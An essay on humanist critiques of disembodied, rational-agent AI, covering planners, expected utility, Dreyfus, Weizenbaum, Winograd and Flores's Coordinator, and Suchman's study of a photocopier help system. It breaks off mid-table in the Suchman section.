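# Humanist critiques of the disembodied, rational agent in AI, and their use in technical practice

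## The rational agent and three complaints against it

Since the 1960s, philosophers, anthropologists, historians and cultural theorists have argued that much research in artificial intelligence (AI) starts from a poor picture of an intelligent being. They call the picture disembodied because it treats intelligence as independent of the body, culture, and physical and social surroundings. Some also call it hyperrational because it makes goal-directed reasoning the essence of mind and treats emotion, habit and custom as marginal. A few of these critics were engineers and tried to build alternatives.

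### Agents, planners and maximisers

In AI, an agent is anything that acts in an environment. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* counts worms, dogs, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. On their definition, an agent acts intelligently when its actions suit its circumstances and goals. In another textbook also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) write that an agent receives percepts through sensors and acts through effectors, and that a performance measure determines how successful it is. They are wary of asking the agent how well it has done, since some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves.

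An agent, as described so far, can have a body. In the chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, Poole and Mackworth write that agents use a body to interact with their environment, though they reserve "embodied" for agents with a physical body. The critics mostly object to what designers put between the sensors and the effectors. A rational agent, as the term is used here, chooses the actions that best achieve its goals, given its beliefs. This ideal has two standard forms.

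One is the planner. The designer gives the program a description of the world (the initial state), a goal, and a list of operators. An operator is an action together with its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can act, and its effects, which hold afterwards. The program searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. The computer scientist Phoebe Sengers (1999), in *Practices for a Machine Culture*, notes that this problem is much narrower than the question it replaces, which is how to decide what to do. AI researchers call it formalization when they replace an everyday notion with a definition precise enough to program.

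The other form is the maximiser of expected utility, which can cope with uncertainty about what an action will bring. The expected utility of an act *A* is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here *O* is the set of possible outcomes and *o* is any one of them. *P<sub>A</sub>(o)* is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *A*, and *U(o)* is its utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead,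 she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The best choice therefore depends on how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as on the order in which she ranks them.

The function *U* is a preference model, which describes what someone wants by assigning numbers to outcomes. These preferences need not be selfish, a point that critics of "economic" reason sometimes miss. A parent who would die for a child can maximise expected utility as well as a miser can. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that people whose preferences meet certain conditions choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists these conditions. One of them is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer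 one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them, so the agent cannot treat them as incomparable.

### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Suppose a guest wakes before her hosts and wants coffee. For a planner, the initial state might record that the kettle is empty, that the ground coffee is in the left cupboard, the cafetière in the right cupboard and a cup on the shelf. The goal is a cup with hot coffee in it. The operators could look like this:

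| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill kettle | kettle is empty | kettle holds water |
| Boil | kettle holds water | water is hot |
| Fetch *x* from *y* | *x* is in or on *y* | agent has *x* |
| Brew | agent has coffee and cafetière, water is hot | cafetière holds coffee |
| Pour | cafetière holds coffee, agent has cup | cup holds hot coffee |

The program works back from the goal and finds that pouring requires a full cafetière and a cup, that brewing requires hot water, grounds and the cafetière, and so on. It returns seven steps: fill, boil, fetch the coffee, fetch the cafetière, brew, fetch the cup, pour. If the description is right and nobody moves anything, the plan will work, and a careful designer can prove it.

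But a guest does not know where the coffee is. She fills the kettle anyway, since nearly any hot drink will need it. While it heats, she opens the cupboard above it, because people tend to keep coffee there, and finds a jar of instant, so she no longer needs the cafetière. She takes a cup from the draining rack, passing over the one with the child's name on it. She closes the cupboard quietly and leaves the last of the milk for her hosts. If she had found only tea, she would have made tea and not thought of the morning as a failure.

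A planning researcher can answer all this by adding an operator for opening cupboards, letting the program plan again after each surprise, and assigning a probability to each cupboard and a large negative utility to waking the household. The guest's ease doesn't settle how her mind works either, since a fast, unconscious planner could in principle produce the same behaviour. But the example does show how much somebody has to write down before the search can begin. Critics call the part that people never write down background understanding, meaning the practical know-how and shared customs they rely on without stating them. Whether an engineer could ever finish writing it down is disputed. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the planning model on different grounds, arguing that people work out what to do in the circumstances and use plans as one resource among others.

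### Where the ideal came from

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described what became known as the General Problem Solver, or GPS. The program compared the current state of a puzzle with the desired one and looked for an operator that would reduce the difference. If that operator could not yet be applied, GPS made meeting its preconditions a new subgoal and repeated the process. Sengers places GPS among the earliest examples of classical AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules, search and planning and was the dominant approach from the 1950s to the 1980s.

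The historian Paul Edwards places this work in the context of Cold War politics. In *We Defend Every Place* (1996), the opening chapter of his book *The Closed World*, he describes a way of thinking in Cold War America that treated world politics as a single system which a central authority could watch and control by computer. He calls it closed-world discourse, and his term "discourse" covers technologies and practices as well as language. His opening case is Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost around $1 billion a year. The US Air Force scattered thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Computers in Thailand turned their signals into moving shapes on a map and guided jets to bomb the corresponding square. The guerrillas learned to set off the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of engines. Officials claimed that the operation had destroyed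 more than 35,000 trucks, but a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that the Air Force's count for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

Edwards argues that the same wartime and Cold War projects, and the social networks around them, shaped both AI and cognitive psychology and helped to make the mind look like a problem-solving, symbol-processing system. As in the planner's kitchen, a tidy internal record takes the place of the world, and trouble starts when the record no longer matches the world. This is a persuasive account of why the idea appealed to people and funders, but a weaker argument against the idea, because a method that came out of an air-defence project may still be a good way to schedule trains.

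Simon is also an awkward target for these complaints. Three years before the GPS report, he had proposed to replace "the global rationality of economic man", the imaginary chooser with complete information, perfect foresight and unlimited power to calculate, with a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage using the information and computing capacity they have. He called this bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, in which the chooser takes the first option that meets a set threshold. He pointed out that applying the full minimax procedure to chess (choosing each move on the assumption that the opponent will always find the best reply) would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

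So "hyperrational" is a poor description of at least one founder of the field, though not an entirely wrong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon kept expected utility as the standard of rational choice in his early writings, and he wrote of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". The limits he described are limits on calculation. He still saw people as problem solvers, and the critics object most to that view.

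By the 1980s some engineers also objected to the rational agent. Sengers uses the term "alternative AI" for research in the 1980s and 1990s that built agents around bodies, situations and reactions instead of internal models and plans. She adds that few systems were purely classical or purely alternative, and that the great majority of researchers kept the classical framework but also worked on the problems it had neglected.

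### Three complaints that critics run together

The complaint that "people are not like this" is descriptive, and psychologists have supplied much of the evidence for it. Expected utility theory predicts many real choices badly. For instance, people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, by a factor of nearly two on average in a 2024 meta-analysis by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer. But a machine need not work as people do. Chess programs examine far more positions than any human player could, and they win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stresses that people's failure to maximise expected utility does not settle whether they should. Someone could accept the whole descriptive complaint, go on building planners that work, and think no less of people for being different.

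The technical complaint is that agents built on the ideal fail. The classic evidence is their uneven performance. According to Sengers, classical programs succeeded at things people find hard, such as chess, but unexpectedly failed at seeing, moving around and routine activity, which people find easy. The technical complaint could be true even if the descriptive complaint were false. If psychologists showed that people do plan every breakfast in full, they might also find that this planning is unconscious and relies on a brain far more powerful than any computer of 1970. A 1970 robot that worked the same way would take hours to plan breakfast, and its failure would not be evidence that the ideal demeans anyone.

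The moral and cultural complaint is that the ideal narrows what counts as human or valuable. The anthropologist Jennifer Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes rationality and intelligence as products of particular histories. Early twentieth-century intelligence tests, she writes, favoured abstract verbal and mathematical reasoning under timed conditions, and institutions used the results to decide who got schooling and jobs. She also discusses Songdo, a South Korean city whose sensors, cameras and predictive software, some of them inside people's homes, are meant to catch illness, congestion and power shortages before they happen. The complaint does not depend on whether such systems work. Even if the software worked perfectly and the residents really were efficient pursuers of goals, one could still object that a city designed around preventing risks has left out much of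 what makes a place good to live in.

Decision theorists have a version of this worry too. If utility covers every worthwhile end, they must be able to determine whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, and there may be no answer. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists such incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the theory. The problem also arises in practice in preference learning, where engineers fit a numerical score to people's choices and train a system to raise it.

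People rely on bodies and customs, and planners have neither. That complaint supports another, that planners fail, only if a machine must do the job the way people do it. This premise was false for chess, but it looked plausible for kitchen work in 1985, and much of the later argument is about how far it holds.

Critics from different disciplines emphasize different complaints. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Martin Heidegger's account of everyday skill, mainly used claims about what people are like to argue that there were things machines could not do. Anthropologists watched people at work and compared what they saw with the models. Historians such as Edwards asked where the ideal came from, and feminist and cultural theorists asked whose idea of reason it was. Some critics came from the technical side, including Terry Winograd, Philip Agre, David Chapman and Sengers. Sengers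 matched styles of agent design to theories of the self.

### What a critique can do for an engineer

A critique can inform technical work by explaining a failure. Agre held that AI inherits philosophical ideas along with their internal tensions, and that the point where a research programme gets stuck is a clue to the tension. Such an explanation is useful to engineers if it helps them predict which tasks will go badly, but they can reasonably ignore it if it only redescribes past failures.

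A humanist critique can also suggest a different design. Agre and Chapman, influenced by Suchman among others, built agents that improvise from moment to moment and use plans as an optional aid.

A critique can also change what counts as success. Winograd and the economist Fernando Flores concluded that computers would never have the background understanding that real intelligence requires, and proposed that they should help people communicate with each other instead. They built a system that kept track of who had agreed to do what at work, a job well suited to a rigid, literal machine. In Russell and Norvig's terms, they replaced the performance measure. This kind of change is easy to overlook because it produces no progress on the old measure.

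There is some reason to think engineers would have made each of these changes anyway. A robot that keeps hitting furniture gives its builder a motive to rethink the design, even if the builder has never read Heidegger. By the 1950s, well before Dreyfus published his first attack on AI in 1965, W. Grey Walter had built small robot "turtles" that sought light and avoided running into things. Sengers herself reports that AI researchers generally attribute the split between classical and alternative AI to tensions in technical practice.

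Citations are a poor guide to how much the humanities influenced technical work. Sengers remarks that admitting an idea came from hermeneutics, feminism or Marxism seldom helps an author in a technical subfield, so some influence probably went unrecorded. Writers who work in both fields, on the other hand, have an incentive to find such influence. Better evidence would be a design feature that the engineering problem alone gave no reason to include. If a second group of engineers had built the same thing without ever reading the critics, that would be evidence against influence.

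## Philosophers against the rule-following mind, 1965–1986

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess its work on AI. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and Newell and Simon led the work he was to assess. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

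Dreyfus supported the insult with AI researchers' own predictions. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated syntax and semantics are. In each area, Dreyfus saw quick success on simple tasks followed by very little progress. He thought the researchers had reached a limit because people do the harder tasks by means that programs lack.

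Dreyfus's clearest case was chess. In a transcript that Simon had published, a player thinking aloud noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but he asked how the player had found the rook. By Newell and Simon's own estimate, people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and its defenders first. Dreyfus answered that cues from all over the board make one area look promising, without the player attending to any of them. He borrowed William James's phrase "the fringes of consciousness" for this marginal awareness.

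A defender of Newell and Simon could say that the player counts unconsciously until finding the rook. Dreyfus replied that if unconscious counting were that fast and accurate, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting halfway through. This is a good objection, but a mind or a machine could recognise familiar patterns quickly and then check them slowly. In 1973 Simon and William Chase proposed something like this, suggesting that chess masters have tens of thousands of patterns in memory.

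### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus traced the researchers' optimism to one belief, that all thinking consists of simple, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he divided it into four assumptions:

1. Biological: at some level, usually that of neurons, the brain works by discrete operations, with something like on/off switches.
2. Psychological: the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules, as a computer program does.
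3. Epistemological: rules can capture everything that people understand, whether or not people follow those rules themselves.
4. Ontological: everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts, each of which holds independently of the others and of any situation.

Dreyfus thought neurophysiologists had already found the biological assumption false. If a neuron's firing rate is what matters, a single pulse is not a symbol, and the brain is more like an analogue device than a digital one. He added that even a digital brain would have done little to support Newell and Simon's view, since it might be a randomly connected network of neurons with no program.

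Dreyfus used the researchers' own data against the psychological assumption. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of GPS with those of a person solving the same logic problem, and had found five discrepancies. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS had no mechanism for doing. They still concluded that a finite set of laws could explain the behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person. Dreyfus also pointed out that a program can reproduce a process even if the process is not itself a program, just as planets do not solve differential equations to stay in orbit.

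An engineer who doesn't care how people think can give up both of these assumptions. She still needs the epistemological and ontological assumptions, because she has to write rules that produce the right behaviour and to supply the data for them.

### Does every rule need another rule?

Dreyfus took his main argument against the epistemological assumption from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In steps, it goes like this:

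1. Suppose that all intelligent behaviour consists in applying rules.
2. To apply a rule, one has to recognise that the present situation calls for it.
3. Recognising this is itself intelligent behaviour.
4. So, by step 1, it requires a further rule about when to apply the original rule.
5. One has to apply the further rule too, which requires yet another rule, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can apply infinitely many rules before acting, and yet people act.
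7. So some intelligent behaviour does not consist in applying rules.

The guest who wanted coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen used the rule of thumb that people keep coffee near the kettle. On the view these philosophers attacked, that the mind works by following rules, she needs a second rule to know that this holds in homes but perhaps not in laboratories, and a third to tell which of the two she is in.

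The obvious reply is that the regress ends in a mechanism. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 18 degrees needs no second rule for when to apply the first, because a strip of metal bends and closes a circuit. A computer's processor carries out its basic instructions in the same way. Step 3 is therefore false at that level, where selecting the next operation is a physical event that takes no intelligence. This reply defeats the argument as it stands. Otherwise, the argument would also prove that brains cannot produce intelligent behaviour by physical means, and Dreyfus believed that they do.

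Dreyfus anticipated the reply that a computer also reads some things without a rule, such as the holes in a punched card or the signal from a television camera. He granted this, but disputed whether these were suitable places to stop. According to Wittgenstein, people stop asking for rules when the meaning of a rule is obvious in their situation, given what they are trying to do. Dreyfus argued that a computer is not in a situation in this sense, so it has to start from features that mean the same thing everywhere, much as a baby herring gull feeds when it sees a red spot. People don't seem to have such fixed responses. But he admitted that this was an argument from appearances, and that a full refutation would have to show that the world cannot be analysed into determinate data.

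So the regress does not refute AI without an argument against the ontological assumption, and there is a gap in how Dreyfus moves from one to the other. A person may have no fixed response to anything in a kitchen even though each cell in her retina responds to light in a fairly fixed way. Her brain combines millions of these responses differently on different occasions. Dreyfus had accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, though he thought the calculation hopeless in practice. That leaves him with a narrower claim about programs whose basic data are facts about kettles, chairs and homes that somebody has written down in advance. This claim covers most of the AI of 1972 but is much weaker than the title of his book implies. Language models, whose builders do not write such facts down, reopened the question decades later.

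### Facts, situations and bodies

Dreyfus has a better case against facts of that kind. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and a million for great intelligence. He suggested that anyone who doubted these figures multiply them by ten. Dreyfus thought the difficulty was how a machine with a million facts would find the few that matter.

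Dreyfus's example was betting on horses. Age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, but occasionally it matters that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checks every such possibility will never place its bet, but if it rules them out in advance, it will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would catch. The example proves less than Dreyfus wanted, since most people at a racetrack would also overlook the allergy, and he conceded that the machine might beat the average handicapper. Still, it describes a real problem, because people somehow think of the relevant fact without going through the irrelevant ones, and nobody in 1965 could explain how.

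Dreyfus also argued that facts alone do not determine which facts are relevant. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had imagined a story in which little John finds his toy box. It continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers understand at once that this is a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could, because it would have to know too many facts, such as the sizes of pens and boxes. Minsky suggested giving the program some common-sense geometry and physics. Dreyfus answered that if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be in a fountain pen. The usual sizes of pens and boxes are the same in both cases, but one has to know what sort of scene it is to tell how they bear on the sentence.

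John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford, had tried to define situations as physical states, with "being at home" as one of his examples. Dreyfus pointed out that people can be at home while in the backyard, and can be inside a house they own without being at home if their furniture hasn't arrived.

He concluded that people have an implicit understanding of the human situation and pick particular facts out of it as they need them. The guest relied on this background understanding in the kitchen. He thought it was a mistake to imagine this understanding as a long list that people have memorised and forgotten about. Recognising a chair, for example, involves the shape of the human body, the institution of furniture and the inevitability of fatigue, and each of these makes sense only along with many other things.

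Minsky had complained that people who appeal to insight or "gestalt" confuse naming the problem with solving it. This is also a fair objection to Dreyfus's "fringes of consciousness." Dreyfus could reply that he never promised to build anything, but he warned engineers without offering them a design.

In a 1965 footnote, Dreyfus mentioned the view that intelligence needs a body, credited it to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and declined to defend it. By 1972 he had given it a chapter, where he wrote that anyone who wants to reduce behaviour to a program has to do without the body, and so continues a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, that treats the body as an obstacle to reason. He came closest to explaining how people take in a scene as a whole when he said that their bodies already know how to get about in it. Skills also transfer in a way that is hard to explain as a list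 of movements. Someone who has learned to write with a pen can write on a blackboard in letters a foot high, using different muscles, without learning to write again.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill in five stages, from novice to expert. A beginning driver changes gear at set speeds, while an expert changes gear without thinking about speed or rules. They argued that an engineer who asks an expert for rules will therefore get a beginner's rules. The usual reply is that the expert might still be following the rules unconsciously, a possibility that asking the driver can neither confirm nor rule out.

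### Papert's reply and a game of chess

The reception was hostile. Anthony Oettinger, who had pioneered machine translation at Harvard and become disillusioned with it, wrote in his preface to the 1972 book that Dreyfus's targets had "simply shouted loud" when they could have corrected his mistakes. The longest reply was a memo by Seymour Papert of MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Papert mocked what he took to be Dreyfus's claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. More seriously, he charged that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed.

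This is a reasonable complaint about the racetrack example, but it doesn't apply to the case of the man standing in his unfurnished house, which depends on what "at home" means. Papert also mentions that people had told him not to bother defending Simon, since others really had made false claims about the field's achievements.

The memo has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" followed by one called "Nor Can Dreyfus".

 

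The joke refers to 1967, when Dreyfus played a game against Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost.

Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and that programs might be near the limit of what they could do. When he lost to Greenblatt's program two years later, the first statement was out of date and the second looked wrong, at least for chess. His defeat was good evidence that he was a poor judge of what programmers would manage next. He had also allowed that a machine could in principle calculate chess out completely, but suspected that programs relying on rules of thumb would meet a limit in principle. Because Greenblatt's program used such rules, the defeat counts a little against this bolder suggestion too.

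But the game did not show that people play chess by counting out moves, or that a chess program could find its way around a kitchen. Dreyfus had put chess in a different class from everyday activity because its rules and pieces are completely defined. Simon's deadline for a computer world champion passed in the same year, and no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. By 1986 McCarthy, in a reply to the Dreyfus brothers, was willing to call their history of the field "approximately correct". He complained mainly that they had left out his own programme for giving computers common sense, which he had expected since 1958 to be difficult.

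### Weizenbaum on judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, disliked how his colleagues treated Dreyfus. He later told Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, that he had made a point of being seen at lunch with Dreyfus. His own argument differed from Dreyfus's. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs.

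In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum granted much of what Dreyfus denied. *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but should not be given such tasks. He thought they might even reach "correct" decisions, but on a basis that no human being should accept. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book stresses his distinction between deciding, which is calculation and can eventually be programmed, and choosing, which depends on judgement and so takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

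McCarthy once asked Weizenbaum in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He held that a defendant is owed judgement by someone who has lived as a human being among others, which a computer would not have done even if it could know everything the judge knows.

Weizenbaum makes two arguments. The first is that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, so their decisions will be worse. This is a prediction about machines, and it could be refuted in the same way as Dreyfus's remarks about chess. The second is that letting a machine make certain decisions wrongs the people affected, however good the decisions are. No improvement in the machine could refute this, but it needs a defence that Weizenbaum only partly gives. Human judges can be tired or prejudiced, and a defendant might reasonably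 prefer a consistent calculation to a bad-tempered judge, whatever the judge's experience of life. The argument is more convincing for psychotherapy, where being understood by another person may be much of what the patient came for.

Weizenbaum also objected to the rational agent on moral grounds, because he worried about how computers affect people's picture of themselves. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that computers had only amplified older pressures towards a "rationalistic" view of society and a "mechanistic" image of man.

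### Winograd changes his mind

Around 1970 the best evidence that Dreyfus was wrong about language was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote as a doctoral student at MIT. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on it, and the program answered and moved the objects. For example, when told to pick up a big red block, it parsed the sentence, searched its records for a matching object, and found that another block was on top of it. Clearing the top became a subgoal, so the program found a free space, moved the upper block there and then lifted the red one. If the user asked why it had moved the upper block, it could trace the step back to the goal.

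SHRDLU worked because a list of facts can fully describe a table with a few blocks on it. In the 1979 edition of his book, Dreyfus argued that researchers could not build up the everyday world by joining such "microworlds" together. The world of business, for example, makes sense only to people who already understand a good deal about wanting, owning and trusting, so it is not a separate system with its own facts.

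Winograd moved to Stanford, found it hard to extend his methods to ordinary language, and came to agree with much of this. He was in contact with Dreyfus and worked with Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, who introduced him to Heidegger's philosophy. Winograd and Flores's book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), uses two ideas to make the case.

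Winograd and Flores illustrate the idea of background with a short conversation in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes, and when asked where, replies, "In the cells of the eggplant." The answer is true but useless. A programmer could exclude it by defining "water" as drinkable liquid in a container, but that definition would be wrong if the person asking was worried about damp. What the word means depends on why the person is asking, and speakers rarely say why, because they rely on each other to know.

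The other idea is breakdown. Heidegger's example was a hammer, which a carpenter does not notice as an object with properties until it slips or breaks. Winograd and Flores applied this to typing. A practised typist attends to what she is writing, and notices the keyboard, the cable and the software only when a letter fails to appear. Winograd and Flores concluded that a designer ought to think about where breakdowns will occur and what people will be able to do about them. They also concluded that a program can deal only with the objects and properties that its programmers anticipated. This describes SHRDLU well. As a claim about all possible computers, it has the same weakness as Dreyfus's, since it assumes that programmers will always choose the objects and properties.

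Winograd and Flores's proposal to give computers only jobs that need no background had precedents. In 1965 Dreyfus recommended that people and machines cooperate. He suggested that a chess player could pick the interesting area of the board and let a computer count out the possible moves, and he credited Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and the engineer John Pierce with similar proposals. Winograd and Flores went further by specifying the job and bringing a product to market.

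### The Coordinator

In the 1980s, Flores's company, Action Technologies, sold businesses a message system called The Coordinator. Its design was based on speech-act theory, the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle on what people do by speaking. Someone who says "I'll send it on Friday", for example, is making a promise rather than describing the future. Winograd and Flores thought that organisations operate through requests and promises, and that work goes wrong when people lose track of them.

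Suppose that Anna needs a budget from Ben by Friday. In ordinary e-mail she would just write to him. In The Coordinator she chose "request" from a menu, wrote her message, and entered the dates by which she wanted a reply and the finished work. The program then offered each of them a limited set of moves. Simplified, they were as follows:

| Stage | Whose turn | Main moves |
|---|---|---|
| Anna has made a request | Ben | promise, decline, make a counter-offer |
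| Ben has made a counter-offer | Anna | accept it, propose something else, withdraw |
| Ben has promised | Ben | report that the work is done, or revoke the promise |
| Ben has reported that it is done | Anna | declare herself satisfied, or say that it isn't finished |

Anna could also cancel along the way, and both could send free-form messages. The program recorded only which move each of them had chosen, without interpreting what they wrote, and so could list the promises that were still open or overdue. Ben could say that he had finished, but only Anna could close the matter.

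This is a neat answer to Dreyfus, because the computer keeps the records and the people supply the understanding. But many users didn't want The Coordinator, and some of its detractors called it "naziware". Christine Bullen and John Bennett, who interviewed users of several such systems around 1990, found that people tended to use The Coordinator as plain e-mail and ignore the categories.

Lucy Suchman, then at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, gave the dislike a theoretical basis. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, presented at a conference in 1993 and published in a journal in 1994, she argued that designers who adopt speech-act theory also adopt an agenda of discipline and control over the people in an organisation. They require workers to declare their intentions in terms the designers have chosen, and the system records what the workers declare. If Anna is Ben's manager, he can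 no longer answer her request with "I'll see what I can do", even though both of them know roughly what it means. He has to promise or decline on the record, and declining may not be a real option.

Winograd replied in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (1994) that she had misunderstood how he meant people to use the theory. He distinguished a formal model that claims to describe all of someone's behaviour from a formal structure that people use to communicate and keep records. Businesses, for example, use accounting procedures without supposing that these describe everything that happens there. He argued that people in a large organisation spread over many places need some uniformity because they cannot always clear up vagueness in person.

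Suchman answered in 1995 that the politics of categories depends on who gets to define them. She also noted that Winograd and Flores had started by assuming that communication in organisations was in disarray, which made their system look like a remedy.

Winograd is right that a form need not be a theory of the people who fill it in, and that large organisations need forms. But his comparison with accounting does not help him as much as he thought, because accounting is also one of the main ways in which managers control what people do, and accountants do not usually let the people they audit choose the categories. Suchman's question would still apply even if everyone agreed that the categories were useful. But she was mostly analysing the theory behind the system, and we can't tell from her argument alone how often the system changed who had power over whom. In a group of equals who had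 chosen it, the same menu might have protected Ben from vague demands.

Winograd and Flores had argued that people depend on an understanding they cannot make fully explicit, yet their system asked users to make their intentions explicit several times a day. Its categories came from Searle, whose theory sorts speech acts into a few types, while the warning about explicitness came from Heidegger. Other engineers have built similar systems without drawing on either philosopher. Many help-desk and bug-tracking systems also move a request from open to resolved, and often the person who made it has to confirm that it can be closed. An organisation that keeps losing requests has reason enough to build such a system. The counter-offer and the explicit labelling of promises are harder to explain without the philosophy, and many users ignored that part of the system.

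## Anthropologists study plans and expertise, 1985–1996

In the early 1980s Xerox advertised a large photocopier with a picture of a man in a white lab coat assuring customers that they only had to press a green button. Customers complained that the machine was "too complicated", and a group of customer service managers took the complaint to PARC, the company's Palo Alto research centre, where Suchman was working as a doctoral student in anthropology. She spent about twenty hours in offices watching people use the copier for the first time, but she couldn't explain their confusion because she was as confused as they were, so she needed recordings that she could replay.

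Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that she persuaded her colleagues to install a copier at PARC and invite their co-workers to try it. One early recording shows the linguist Ronald Kaplan struggling with the machine alongside Allen Newell, who had written GPS with Simon. Because the scientists had plenty of trouble too, she concluded that customers were failing because this particular machine was new to them, not because they lacked technical sophistication.

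Some of Suchman's colleagues built an "expert help system" to coach people through their copying. They based it on the planning model, the view that action is the execution of a plan formed in the mind beforehand. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, treated the system as a test of that view. Hubert Dreyfus sat on her thesis committee, and she cites his reading of Heidegger, but she also had a record of breakdowns in communication between people and a machine, which he had lacked. The thesis became a book in 1987. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls it a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science.

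### How the help system worked

The system was a computer with a screen, attached to the copier. The user first answered questions about her original and the copies she wanted. Her answers selected a plan, which the screen showed her as instructions, one display at a time. The last instruction in each display called for an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensors detected it, the next display appeared.

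The program chose what to display by working backwards from the end of the job, much as the coffee planner did. To copy a page of a book, for example, the user had to open a hinged unit called the Bound Document Aid, put the book on the glass, slide a cover over it and press Start. The program checked whether the job was finished, then whether everything was ready for Start, and so on back to a requirement that did not yet hold. It then displayed the instruction for that step.

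This often worked well. One pair copied a page, found it was too large for standard paper, and began again with the reduction feature switched on. The book was still on the glass and the cover was closed, so the program skipped those steps and went straight to Start. One of the women had correctly predicted that a Start box would appear, because it had appeared the time before, although the program had no record of that earlier attempt.

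### The wrong cover

Suchman videotaped first-time users and encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is going on, and so explain their thinking without being asked by a researcher. She set out the transcripts in four columns: what the users did and said that the machine could not detect, the few actions that it could, what the machine showed the users, and the designers' reason for showing it.

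The table below condenses part of one tape, in which the same pair are making their first copy from a bound journal.

| Not available to the machine | Available to the machine | Available to the users | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find the latch, struggle with it and lift the unit | Unit open | Instructions to put the original on the glass and slide the document cover left over it | With the unit open, the page can go on the glass |
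| They take "document cover" to mean the whole unit. One of them notices the word "left", but they shut the unit anyway | Unit closed | Instructions to pull the latch and raise the unit | Users must open the unit to copy a book |
| One decides that they must have done the step correctly. The other laughs that she "just banged it down" | Nothing | No change | The unit is still closed |
| They reread the instructions, see that they have already followed them, and follow them again | Unit open | Instructions about the original and the cover, as before | With the unit open, the page can go on the glass |
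| They search inside the unit and find a smaller cover | Document cover closed | Instruction to press Start | The copier is ready to print |

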